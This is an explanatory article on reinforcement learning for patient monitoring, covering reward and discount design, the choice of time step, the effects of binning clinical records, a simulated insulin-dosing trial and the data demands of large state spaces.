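# Reinforcement learning for patient monitoring: reward design, state explosion and uncontrolled learning

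## What the agent sees, does and is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward that follows each one. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. In patient monitoring, the environment is the patient, the devices on the patient and, usually, the clinicians who answer the alerts. The method became famous through game-playing programs, but it also suits medicine, where much of care consists of measuring, adjusting something and measuring again. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies and found that medical research on the method had risen sharply since 2020, partly because more people wear devices that measure them all day.

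Type 1 diabetes is a clear example. The pancreas no longer makes insulin, so the person must take it for life. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, which damages organs over years, and too much can lower glucose enough to cause confusion or unconsciousness. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses the usual target, which is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre for as much of the time as possible. Many people now wear a glucose sensor and a pump that responds to its readings. The Omnipod 5, the pump in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, adjusts insulin delivery every five minutes, or 288 times a day, based on current and predicted glucose.

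Suppose an agent took over those decisions. The time step is the interval between decisions, here five minutes. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the patient at that moment and includes the glucose reading, its recent direction, the injected insulin that is still working, and perhaps a meal. The agent then takes an action, which is to set the insulin dose for the next five minutes. It then receives a reward, a number that scores what followed. A simple reward would be 1 if the next reading is in the target range and 0 if it is not. Adding these rewards over a day and dividing by 288, the number of steps in a day, gives the share of readings in range. Engineers often use costs instead, which are negative rewards. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, and a trajectory is one wearer's sequence of states, actions and rewards.

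The state has to include more than the latest reading. Most of the mathematics assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Glucose alone breaks this assumption, because a reading of 120 just after a large insulin dose and a reading of 120 with no active insulin lead to different glucose levels an hour later. Steimle and Denton, in *Markov Decision Processes for Screening and Treatment of Chronic Diseases*, recommend including any relevant history in the state. The sensor cannot supply all of that history, so wearers of the MiniMed 780G, the pump in *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability*, must still announce their meals.

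### Adding up the reward

Insulin does little in five minutes and a good deal over the next few hours, so the reward that arrives straight after a dose is almost no guide to whether the dose was right. The agent's objective is therefore a total over time, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below one. The sum counts the first reward in full, multiplies the second by $\gamma$ and the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five-minute steps, a reward one hour later counts for about 28 per cent of its full value. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) also interpret $\gamma$ as the probability at each step that the process continues. Under that interpretation,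 the agent plans over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or about ten when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Since nobody knows the future rewards in advance, the agent works with their expected total. The action value, written $Q$, is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

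Everything after the first term is itself a discounted total, one step later. Writing it that way gives the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

The value of an action now is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. For the best possible policy, the agent takes the best action at the next step too, and the equation becomes

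$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s_{t+1}, a') \,\right]$$

In a made-up example, a wearer's glucose is 100 and falling. Whether the pump keeps delivering insulin or pauses, the next reading will be in range, so both actions earn 1. But continuing leads to a state worth 4 and pausing leads to a state worth 8, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the action values are 4.6 and 8.2. The difference comes entirely from the discounted value of the next state. An agent that had the correct $Q^*$ for every state could pick the action with the highest value each time. Q-learning, a common family of methods, estimates these values from experience. It starts with guesses, and after each step it moves the guess for the action just taken towards the observed reward plus the discounted highest guess for the next state.

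### Whose data, and whose risk

Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of medical machine learning, involves no decisions by the model. Developers train a model on past records, each with a known answer, such as whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours, and the model learns to predict the answer for new patients. Mistakes during training harm nobody, but after release a wrong prediction can harm a patient if a clinician acts on it or gets no warning because of it.

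Offline reinforcement learning also uses past records, but it learns from trajectories, which show the patient's state, what the clinicians did and what happened next. The records don't show which action was right, because nobody knows what would have followed a different dose. The clinicians' pattern of decisions is called the behaviour policy, and the records contain no evidence about actions in situations where clinicians never tried them. Learning from records puts no patient at risk, so the first patients treated under the new policy bear all the risk at once. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that most healthcare work is offline, because trying out unsafe actions on patients is unacceptable.

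In online learning, the agent updates its policy from its own actions on current patients. To learn what an action does, it must sometimes explore by taking one that does not currently look best. A poor choice can harm the current patient, while later patients get most of the benefit of what the agent learns. Gazi and colleagues point out that algorithms with good long-run guarantees can still do very badly early on, when they have little data. The first patients to enroll face this risk, and it is hard to explain to them.

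A simulator avoids the problem to the extent that it is accurate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) trained agents on 30 virtual patients. With offline learning, the patients spent 65.3 per cent of the time in the healthy glucose range, compared with 61.6 per cent under the strongest existing method, without an increase in low-glucose events. Offline learning also needed less than a tenth of the training samples that online learning needed to become stable.

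### Decisions in intensive care, on a ward and at home

Intensive care has attracted the most visible research because its records are dense and the stakes are high. Agents there choose ventilator settings, sedation, or fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for sepsis. The state combines fixed facts such as age and existing illness with vital signs and laboratory results, as in the 2020 review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), the patients are children on a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body, and the reward combines changes in physiological stability with occasional assessments of brain injury.

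On a ward, the agent may decide which patients to monitor. *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care* (Boehmer, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies a Ugandan hospital with about 9,000 deliveries a year and too few wireless monitors. Every mother wears one for a minimum period after birth and does not get it back once staff remove it. The agent therefore has a real choice only when a new mother arrives and every device is in use, and it must decide whose monitor to give her. In the experiments, the state holds each vital sign's current value and its recent variability. The reward is zero while all signs are normal and falls steeply as they leave the normal range. The agent beat the best simple rule by up to a factor of four, though only in simulation, and mostly on vital signs modelled from intensive-care patients in Boston.

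At home, the agent's actions are smaller and more frequent, and nobody is standing by. Besides setting a pump, an agent might advise the person on the size and timing of insulin doses and carbohydrate intake, as in *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and Shi, 2026). It might also decide whether now is a good time to send a message suggesting a walk, as the HeartSteps programme does. A badly timed message is annoying, and enough of them will make the person delete the app, but a bad insulin dose can put someone in hospital. Zhao argues that low-stakes, reversible actions can support cautious online learning, while medication may need prior evidence and close oversight.

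### When to watch more closely

A service that monitors patients at home also has to decide how closely to monitor each one. Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring*, reduce this decision to a model small enough to solve completely. The patient's health is a whole number $h$ from 0 to $H$, where higher is better. A patient at 0 is in critical condition, needs emergency care and leaves the model. At each time step, the service chooses ordinary or intensive monitoring. Intensive monitoring could mean more frequent review of the data, a phone call or a visit.

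Health then moves by one level. It rises with probability $\lambda_o$ under ordinary monitoring and $\lambda_i$ under intensive monitoring, and otherwise falls. (At the top level, a rise leaves it unchanged.) The probability $\lambda_i$ is at least as large as $\lambda_o$ because intensive monitoring in this model includes whatever clinicians do in response. The agent incurs a cost of $C_o$ for each step of ordinary monitoring, $C_i$ for each step of intensive monitoring, which is more of a burden on the patient, and a much larger $C_c$ when health reaches level 0.

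Let $V(h)$ be the lowest expected total of discounted costs from level $h$. The Bellman equation, with a minimum because these are costs, reads

$$V(h) = \min\begin{cases} C_o + \gamma\,[\lambda_o V(h+1) + (1-\lambda_o) V(h-1)] & \text{(ordinary)} \\ C_i + \gamma\,[\lambda_i V(h+1) + (1-\lambda_i) V(h-1)] & \text{(intensive)} \end{cases}$$

with $V(0) = C_c$, and $V(H)$ in place of $V(h+1)$ at the top. Subtracting one line from the other shows that intensive monitoring is worth having when

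$$\gamma(\lambda_i - \lambda_o)\,[V(h-1) - V(h+1)] > C_i - C_o$$

The right side is the extra burden, which is the same at every level. The left side is the expected saving, which is the added chance of going up instead of down, multiplied by the difference in expected cost between one level down and one level up, and discounted by one step. Only the difference in square brackets depends on health. It shrinks as health improves because the critical cost would come later and so is discounted more. *Tiered Service Architecture for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Chandak, Thapa and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model, derives the rate for a case with very many levels, free ordinary monitoring and no intensive monitoring. In that case, $V(h) = C_c\varphi^h$ for a fixed number $\varphi$ below one. If $\lambda_o$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\varphi$ is about 0.85, so each extra level of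 health reduces both the expected cost and the difference by about 15 per cent. At a high enough level of health, the saving is smaller than the extra burden.

One of their cases has six levels above critical, improvement chances of 0.2 and 0.3, costs of 0, 1 and 60, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Intensive monitoring costs 1 extra per step, and solving the equation gives:

| Health level | Expected total cost | Saving from intensive monitoring | Best choice |
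|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 1.59 | intensive |
| 2 | 42.4 | 1.29 | intensive |
| 3 | 35.9 | 1.06 | intensive |
| 4 | 30.6 | 0.88 | ordinary |
| 5 | 26.2 | 0.69 | ordinary |
| 6 | 23.0 | 0.29 | ordinary |

The best policy is to monitor the patient closely at level 3 and below, and less closely above that threshold. In the larger case that Tamizholi and colleagues simulate, with 20 levels, improvement chances of 0.2 and 0.55, and costs of 0, 25 and 50,000, the threshold is 12. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the critical cost relative to the monitoring cost.

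The proof assumes a great many health levels and fairly heavy discounting; for $\lambda_o = 0.2$, it covers discount factors up to about 0.72. Both cases above use 0.9, so the evidence for a threshold there comes from solving the equation numerically, which is good enough for a model this size. Steimle and Denton describe other medical models with thresholds. In one, the best policy starts HIV treatment once the count of a type of white blood cell falls below a limit. In another, a patient accepts a donated liver only when the disease is severe enough, given the quality of the match.

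A threshold is useful because a clinician can read it and argue with it. With several health measures, it becomes a boundary curve or surface, as Chandak, Thapa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Control for Remote Patient Monitoring with Multidimensional Health States*. Their example is type 1 diabetes, with time in range as one measure of health and a severe episode of low glucose as a critical state. The same patient could have both a pump making decisions every five minutes and a remote service deciding, far less often, how closely to look at the results.

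This arithmetic assumes that the costs, the health levels and the chances of improvement are known. In practice someone has to choose the costs, and reward design is the problem of choosing rewards so that the policy that scores best is also good for the patient. State explosion occurs when the patient's description includes too many measurements. Ten measurements at five levels each make nearly ten million possible states, most of them with little or no data. The agent can also learn the unknown chances while it is used on current patients, as the algorithm of Tamizholi and colleagues does within set limits. This learning is uncontrolled when nobody has bounded, checked or approved beforehand how the agent's behaviour may change.

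## Choosing how often the agent decides

An agent that sets a pump's dose every five minutes makes 48 decisions in the time that a four-hourly schedule allows one. In principle, the shorter time step cannot make the best possible policy worse, because the agent can still leave the dose alone for four hours. However, *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that common learning methods get worse as the step shrinks, so the policy that the agent learns can deteriorate and its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Long steps cause a different kind of trouble, mostly by distorting the records from which the agent learns.

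### Good and bad actions become hard to tell apart

An action value measures the effect of taking an action for one time step and then following the policy. Suppose that in some state the right infusion rate earns 6 points an hour more than the wrong one. Choosing the wrong rate for one step then loses 24 points if steps last four hours, but only 0.5 points if they last five minutes.

Learned action values always contain some error. An error of around 2 points won't change which action ranks higher when the gap between them is 24 points, but it easily can when the gap is 0.5. With the smaller gap, which rate looks better is mostly chance, and two agents trained on the same records from different random starting points could recommend opposite doses for the same patient. Each wrong choice loses only 0.5 points, but if the error is in the learned values for that state, the agent keeps making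 the same choice, and after four hours the patient has lost the full 24 points.

Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, described this problem while working for the US Air Force, and Tallec and colleagues later proved it in a general setting. Write $\delta$ for the length of the step and $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the total reward to expect from state $s$ under the policy. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = V^{\pi}(s) + \delta\, A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

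where $A^{\pi}(s,a)$, the advantage, is the gain or loss per hour from taking action $a$ instead of what the policy would have done. As $\delta$ shrinks, the advantage settles at a fixed number and the whole last term goes to zero. At the limit, $Q$ is the same for every action and contains no information about which one to take.

The formula also suggests the remedy, which is to learn $V$ and $A$ separately. In the example the wrong rate has an advantage of minus 6 points an hour at any step length, so nothing shrinks. Baird compared the two approaches on a very simple control problem, in which the agent steers a point along a line and pays for its distance from zero and for its speed. With steps of 0.1 time units, ordinary Q-learning needed 239 steps to find the right policy and Baird's method needed 214. With steps of 0.001 units the figures were 9,032 and 216, and with steps of a millionth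 of a unit they were more than ten million and, still, 216. (Since each step was also shorter, the total simulated time that Q-learning needed settled at about ten units. So Q-learning got almost nothing out of the extra decisions, which is a milder failure than the step counts suggest.)

Tallec and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks on simulated pendulums and walking robots. As time steps got shorter, a standard method did worse on two of the robots and became more erratic on the pendulum. Their version of Baird's method kept performing well on three of the five tasks. On the fourth, noise hid any difference, and on the fifth, the method was still somewhat sensitive to step length.

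They also found that short steps make exploration less informative. A common way to explore is to take a random action at a small fraction of steps. With four-hour steps, each trial of a different infusion rate lasts long enough to affect the patient's glucose measurably. With five-minute steps, the trials are so short that their effects average out, and the patient in effect receives a steady blend of the two rates. The agent then takes the risk of exploring without learning much. They solve this by letting the random variation drift slowly, so that a trial lasts for a certain amount of clock time however short the step is.

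Some designers want an agent to learn the whole range of possible total rewards instead of the average, because in medicine a small chance of disaster matters more than the average suggests. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the distributions for different actions also converge as the time step shrinks, though the gap between them can shrink more slowly, with the square root of the step. Going from four hours to five minutes divides the gap between averages by 48 but may divide the gap between distributions by only about 7. Dividing by the step length therefore corrects the averages but not the distributions, so they derived a different correction, which they tested in a simulation of option trading. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) reports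 better results than earlier methods on control benchmarks and a trading task with short, irregular steps. None of these experiments involved patients, so the case for using such methods in an insulin pump rests on solid mathematics and on tests in systems much simpler than a person with diabetes.

### The agent looks less far ahead

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent looks ahead about 100 steps. That is 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, if each step lasts four hours, but only a little over 8 hours if each step lasts five minutes.

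Shortening the step while leaving the discount factor at 0.99 changes the agent's objective. If a dose now would cause a severe low at the same hour tomorrow, discounting reduces the weight of that harm to 94 per cent with four-hour steps and to about 6 per cent with five-minute steps. At the shorter step, the agent could learn to control the next few hours well at the expense of the night, and the designer could not find the cause by inspecting the reward alone.

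The correction is to use a discount factor of $\gamma^{\delta}$ for a step of $\delta$ hours, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for one hour. To keep the 400-hour look-ahead at five-minute steps, the agent needs a factor of about 0.99979 instead of 0.99. This restores the objective, but the agent must now plan over some 4,800 steps. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) points out that when an agent makes more decisions on the way to a goal, it needs more data and exploration becomes harder.

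Rewards also need to be adjusted to the step length. With 1 point for each step in range, a perfect day earns 6 points at four-hour steps and 288 at five-minute steps. A penalty of 100 points for a hospital admission therefore outweighs more than two weeks of perfect control at four-hour steps, but only about eight hours at five-minute steps. Tallec and colleagues treat the running reward as a rate per hour and multiply it by the length of the step. A one-off penalty should not be scaled.

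The monitoring service described earlier has the same ambiguity on a slower time scale. Its discount factor of 0.9 gives it a horizon of about ten days if it decides daily and about ten weeks if it decides weekly. The threshold for intensive monitoring depends on which the designer meant.

### Small errors have more chances to build up

Each decision may take the patient into a state the agent has little or no experience of. If the chance of this is 0.1 per cent per decision, the chance that it happens at least once in a day is $1 - 0.999^{6}$, or 0.6 per cent, with six decisions and $1 - 0.999^{288}$, or 25 per cent, with 288.

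The mistakes that follow the first error can be worse than the error itself. In an unfamiliar state the agent has no good basis for its next action, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the patient further from anything in its training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this for imitation, in which an agent learns by supervised learning to copy an expert's decisions. If the agent errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, it can make up to about $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ decisions, because it has $T$ chances to go wrong and may then get all the remaining decisions wrong too. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent, this bound is about 0.04 mistakes a day for six daily decisions and 83 for 288. An agent that can return to familiar states will do much better than this worst case.

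Both calculations assume that the chance of error per decision stays the same when decisions become shorter. If a five-minute decision were only one forty-eighth as likely to go wrong as a four-hour one, the daily chance of error would be 0.6 per cent in both cases. Whether this assumption holds depends on where the errors come from. A sensor glitch or a misread state can occur at any decision, so more decisions mean more errors. But a wrong rate held for five minutes affects the patient less than the same rate held for four hours, and the next reading gives the agent a chance to correct it. Whether shorter steps help or harm therefore depends on whether the agent has learned to recover from its errors.

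For steps between the two extremes, the same assumptions give these figures:

| Time step | Decisions a day | Gap between right and wrong rate (points) | Look-ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 | Discount factor for a 400-hour look-ahead | Chance per day of an unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 | 24 | 400 hours | 0.99 | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 6 | 100 hours | 0.9975 | 2.4% |
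| 15 minutes | 96 | 1.5 | 25 hours | 0.9994 | 9.2% |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 0.5 | 8 hours | 0.9998 | 25% |

### Long steps scramble the order of events

Many researchers have used four-hour steps, but mainly for convenience, so that table doesn't show that four hours is a safe choice. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, while the standard mathematics requires regular steps. Researchers therefore divide each patient's record into equal time windows and summarise what happened in each, a method usually called binning.

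Averages can hide the events that matter most. A patient whose glucose was 50 at the start of a window and 190 at the end has an average of 120, which looks ideal, so the agent never sees the dangerous low. If a nurse changed the infusion three times within the window, the agent sees a single change to an average rate that nobody may have chosen.

Binning also obscures cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures a glucose of 220 at 1.10 pm and raises the insulin at 1.24 pm, and both fall in a window that runs from noon to 4 pm. If the state and the action come from the same window, the state includes readings from after 1.24, which the nurse could not have known and which the extra insulin had already affected. Tang and colleagues (2026) examine this misalignment of states and actions in *Off by a Beat*. The usual fix is to take the state from the window before the action. But then the state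 leaves out the reading of 220, which appears in the data as if it came after the dose. The agent therefore learns from a record in which the nurse raised the insulin for no visible reason and the patient's glucose then went up.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions at a Boston hospital. It found 39,342 high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin and 2,049 low readings followed by a decrease or a stop. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Binning with the usual repair reversed the order of the reading and the insulin change in more than 70 per cent of these pairs, and the share rose as the windows got longer.

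The figure follows almost directly from the delays. A reading and a response 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window unless the reading comes in the last 14 minutes of it, so about 77 per cent of such pairs share a window. With four-hour windows, the share is 94 per cent. Any treatment that staff adjust within minutes of a measurement will have the same problem.

### A simulated trial of the damage

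Reversed pairs in a dataset may not ruin a policy, since the agent might learn enough from the rest of the data. Frost and colleagues therefore ran a trial on simulated patients, where they could compare what an agent was expected to do with what it did. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The patients came from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. The researchers used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test.

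The simulator moves in ten-minute steps. To imitate the irregular timing of real care, the researchers kept each decision about the infusion rate in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. An agent trained directly in the simulator stood in for the clinician. The researchers chose a version that reached only 70 to 80 per cent of the agent's best performance, so that its decisions were competent but left room for improvement, and recorded ten million ten-minute transitions of its care.

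They then prepared the same records in four ways. One version kept the original timing. Another counted a new decision every ten minutes, so a rate held for an hour became six choices of the same rate. The other two averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained three algorithms on each version: behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded decisions, and two forms of offline Q-learning that stay close to the recorded actions. They trained each combination 50 times. The finished agents treated the test patients for up to 48 simulated hours at a time, in one setting with a decision every ten minutes and in another with the original irregular timing.

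With the original timing, both forms of Q-learning did substantially better than the simulated clinician. Results worsened as the timing became more distorted, from ten-minute decisions to two-hour windows to four-hour windows. Every agent trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician whose records it had learned from, and scored up to 60 per cent lower than agents trained on the original timing. The score measures reward on a scale where random dosing gets 0 and the best result gets 1, so this does not mean 60 per cent less time in range. After training on binned data, copying did worst at avoiding extreme glucose levels, which ended nearly all of its episodes early.

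The researchers also estimated each policy's performance from the records alone, as most studies in the field do. For agents trained on binned data, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the agents achieved. For the other versions, the estimates for the two Q-learning methods were reasonably accurate. The agents trained on binned data learned to exploit patterns that binning had created, and the data used to evaluate them contained the same patterns. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because a team could present such an estimate to an ethics committee in good faith, and 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used resampled data.

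Agents trained on the ten-minute version did worse than those trained on the original timing, even in the setting where they could decide every ten minutes. Averages and reversed pairs can't explain this, because the ten-minute version contains neither, and both groups of agents had the same look-ahead. Frost and colleagues suspect compounding errors, since a two-hour infusion had become twelve decisions, each of which could be wrong. That fits the arithmetic above, but one would then expect more episodes to end in extreme glucose, and agents trained on ten-minute decisions tended to have the fewest. They may have lost time in range through many mild errors rather than through rare episodes of extreme glucose.

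The comparison with four-hour windows has weaknesses too. The agents trained on those windows were never tested with one decision every four hours. They had to decide every ten minutes, or at random intervals averaging about an hour, so some of the loss comes from the change of pace and not from the distorted data. All versions used a discount factor of 0.99, but it applied per ten minutes with the original timing and per window in the binned data, so the agents looked ahead about 17 hours in one case and 400 in the other. Decisions were also timed at random, whereas in a hospital a nurse often acts sooner because a patient looks worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler setting may exaggerate the damage. The 60 per cent is best read as a sign of what can go wrong. The over-optimistic estimates are harder to dismiss, because none of these objections explains them.

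### One, two, four and eight hours compared

The closest comparison for real patients concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nearly all research on reinforcement learning for sepsis uses four-hour steps, following an influential 2018 study. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) used the same methods to train policies with one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. At each step, the agent chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise.

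A policy that decides every hour is hard to compare fairly with one that decides every eight hours, because they take different actions on different data. Sun and Tang tested every policy on records prepared at all four step lengths. They converted each long action into a run of identical short ones, and short actions into the nearest long one. The estimates below are for policies trained with a fixed model of what clinicians usually do. The scores can be read as estimated survival percentages, and the clinicians' own score was 94.1.

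| Step at which the policy learned | Score on 1-hour records (95% interval) | Score on 4-hour records (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour policies performed best and most stably overall, but the evidence for this is rather thin. The intervals overlap almost completely, and on four-hour records the policies are nearly indistinguishable. The highest score in the table, 97.6 for the four-hour policy, is based on the equivalent of only 26 patient stays, compared with 47 to 50 for the others in its column. When Sun and Tang replaced the fixed model of clinicians with one that the agent learned alongside its policy, no step length was consistently best.

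Those small effective samples result from short steps, so a designer who shortens the steps to get better data also weakens the evidence about the policy. The estimate gives most weight to stays in which clinicians did what the policy would have done. If clinicians' decisions match the policy's 90 per cent of the time, every decision matches in about 35 per cent of 80-hour stays at eight-hour steps (ten decisions), but in only 0.02 per cent at one-hour steps (80 decisions). Among the candidate policies, the effective sample reached more than 350 stays on eight-hour records but only about 80 on one-hour records.

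Two features of the design probably favoured long steps. To compare step lengths on the same patients, Sun and Tang had to drop stays shorter than eight hours, which may well include patients whose condition changed fastest. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for every step length. At the start of an 80-hour stay, the discounted reward for survival is therefore about 90 points with eight-hour steps and about 45 with one-hour steps. The study shows that nobody had good grounds for treating four hours as the default for sepsis, but it doesn't show that four hours is wrong.

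### Letting the interval vary

There is a way to avoid the choice between chopping up a two-hour infusion and blurring everything around it. In a semi-Markov model, the time between decisions can vary, and the model treats it as part of what happens next. The agent takes an action, the action stays in force for some period $\Delta$, and the next state arrives together with the length of that period. The Bellman equation becomes

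$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R + \gamma^{\Delta} \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for one clock tick, $\Delta$ is the number of ticks until the next decision, and $R$ is the discounted sum of the rewards received before then. In the trial by Frost and colleagues, a tick was ten minutes and $\gamma$ was 0.99. The agent multiplies the value of the next state by 0.99 after holding a rate for ten minutes, and by $0.99^{12}$, or about 0.89, after holding one for two hours. How many hours ahead the agent looks doesn't depend on how often it decides. A two-hour infusion counts as one decision, and a reading at 1.10 still comes before a dose at 1.24.

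Agents trained with this model produced the good results in that trial and did best in both settings, including the one with a decision every ten minutes. *Insulin4RL* (2026) applies the model to insulin in intensive care, measuring time in minutes. This approach is still unusual. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing simulators of medical treatment use fixed time steps, although in practice the timing depends on clinicians' judgement of the patient.

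That last point also limits what a semi-Markov model can do. An agent trained on hospital records learns how long actions last when nurses decide when to come back. If nurses return early to patients who look unwell, a risky dose seems safer in the records than it is, because somebody was usually there to correct it. At home nobody comes back early, so the interval no longer reflects how unwell the patient looks. The model represents the interval correctly but can't detect this change, and the trial doesn't test the problem because its intervals were random.

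The agent can also choose the interval itself, as in *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options*, where each action comes with a duration. This suits remote monitoring, where "look at this patient again in two days" is an ordinary clinical decision. But nobody acts on a worrying reading during a long interval, so it would be sensible to set a maximum length and to let such a reading end the interval early.

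### Settling on a step

The time between decisions has to be shorter than the time in which a wrong action could do serious harm, but there is no point in making it shorter than the time between new readings. For an insulin pump, this leaves a range from a few minutes to a few hours.

Putting measurement, safety checks and learned decisions on separate schedules removes much of the difficulty. A pump could read the sensor every five minutes and stop insulin by a fixed rule whenever glucose is low and falling, while the learned agent sets the basic rate once an hour. The agent then makes 24 decisions a day instead of 288, each with a gap twelve times as large, and the safety rule still protects the patient every five minutes. The records must show the dose the pump delivered as well as the dose the agent requested, or the agent will attribute the safety rule's effects to its own rates.

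Designers should set the discount factor and the running reward per hour or per day, whatever the time step, and then convert them to per-step values. A reviewer can check this quickly by asking how many hours ahead the agent looks.

A team can measure whether the action values are far enough apart by training the same agent several times from different random starting points. In each state, it compares the gap between the values of the best two actions with how much that gap varies between runs. Where the variation is larger than the gap, the choice between the two actions is close to random. This may not matter if the actions are clinically similar, but if one is a high dose and the other a low dose, the team needs a longer time step, a method that learns advantages, or more data.

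The policy's sensitivity to the time step is also worth testing. If it recommends quite different care when the team prepares the same records at one-, two- and four-hour steps, its recommendations depend on how the data were prepared, and an evaluation at a single step length won't reveal this. The test requires the original timestamps, which take little effort to keep from the start of a project. The final test should use the timing that the agent will encounter in service. For a patient at home, that includes a night when the sensor loses its signal for three hours and the last decision stays in force throughout.

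## Describing the patient without too many states

A heart rate of 120 is ordinary in someone climbing stairs but worrying in someone asleep. An agent that observes only heart rate has to treat the two alike, so designers add measurements until the state distinguishes patients who need different care. This can lead to state explosion, because each added measurement multiplies the number of possible states while the amount of data stays the same.

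### How quickly the data run out

A home-monitoring agent that uses the ten five-level measurements mentioned earlier has $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, possible states. With five actions, it has 48.8 million action values to learn, one for each pair of a state and an action. Monitoring a thousand patients for a year, with a decision every five minutes, produces 105 million decisions, or about two per pair.

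Patients spend much more time in some states than in others. Suppose, roughly, that each measurement is normal 80 per cent of the time, is at each of its four abnormal levels 5 per cent of the time, and varies independently of the others. The state in which every measurement is normal then accounts for 11 million of the 105 million decisions. But 97 per cent of the states have six or more abnormal measurements, and each of those averages less than one visit in the whole year. Patients spend only 0.6 per cent of their time in such states, about 56 hours each per year, but monitoring matters most during those hours. Real measurements tend to become abnormal together, so sick patients would occupy fewer states than this. However, readings five minutes apart often fall in the same state, so all the visits to a state might come from one patient on one afternoon.

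Adding the patient's activity, again at five levels, would distinguish a patient climbing stairs from one lying in bed. Sensors also drop out, and the simplest way to represent a gap is to give every measurement a sixth level, "missing".

| Description of the patient | Possible states | State–action pairs | Decisions per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements | 9.8 million | 49 million | 2.2 |
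| Ten measurements and activity | 49 million | 244 million | 0.43 |
| The same, each with a "missing" level | 363 million | 1.8 billion | 0.06 |

How many decisions would be enough? Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, cite the classic guarantee for Q-learning, which is that it finds the correct action values if it visits every pair infinitely often. For a finite amount of data, a standard bound puts the number of observations needed at around

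$$N \approx \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}$$

Here $|S||A|$ is the number of state–action pairs, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in any action value, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and leaves out a constant factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, action values lie between 0 and 100. Estimating them all to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 830,000 observations of each pair, but the thousand patients provide only two observations of each.

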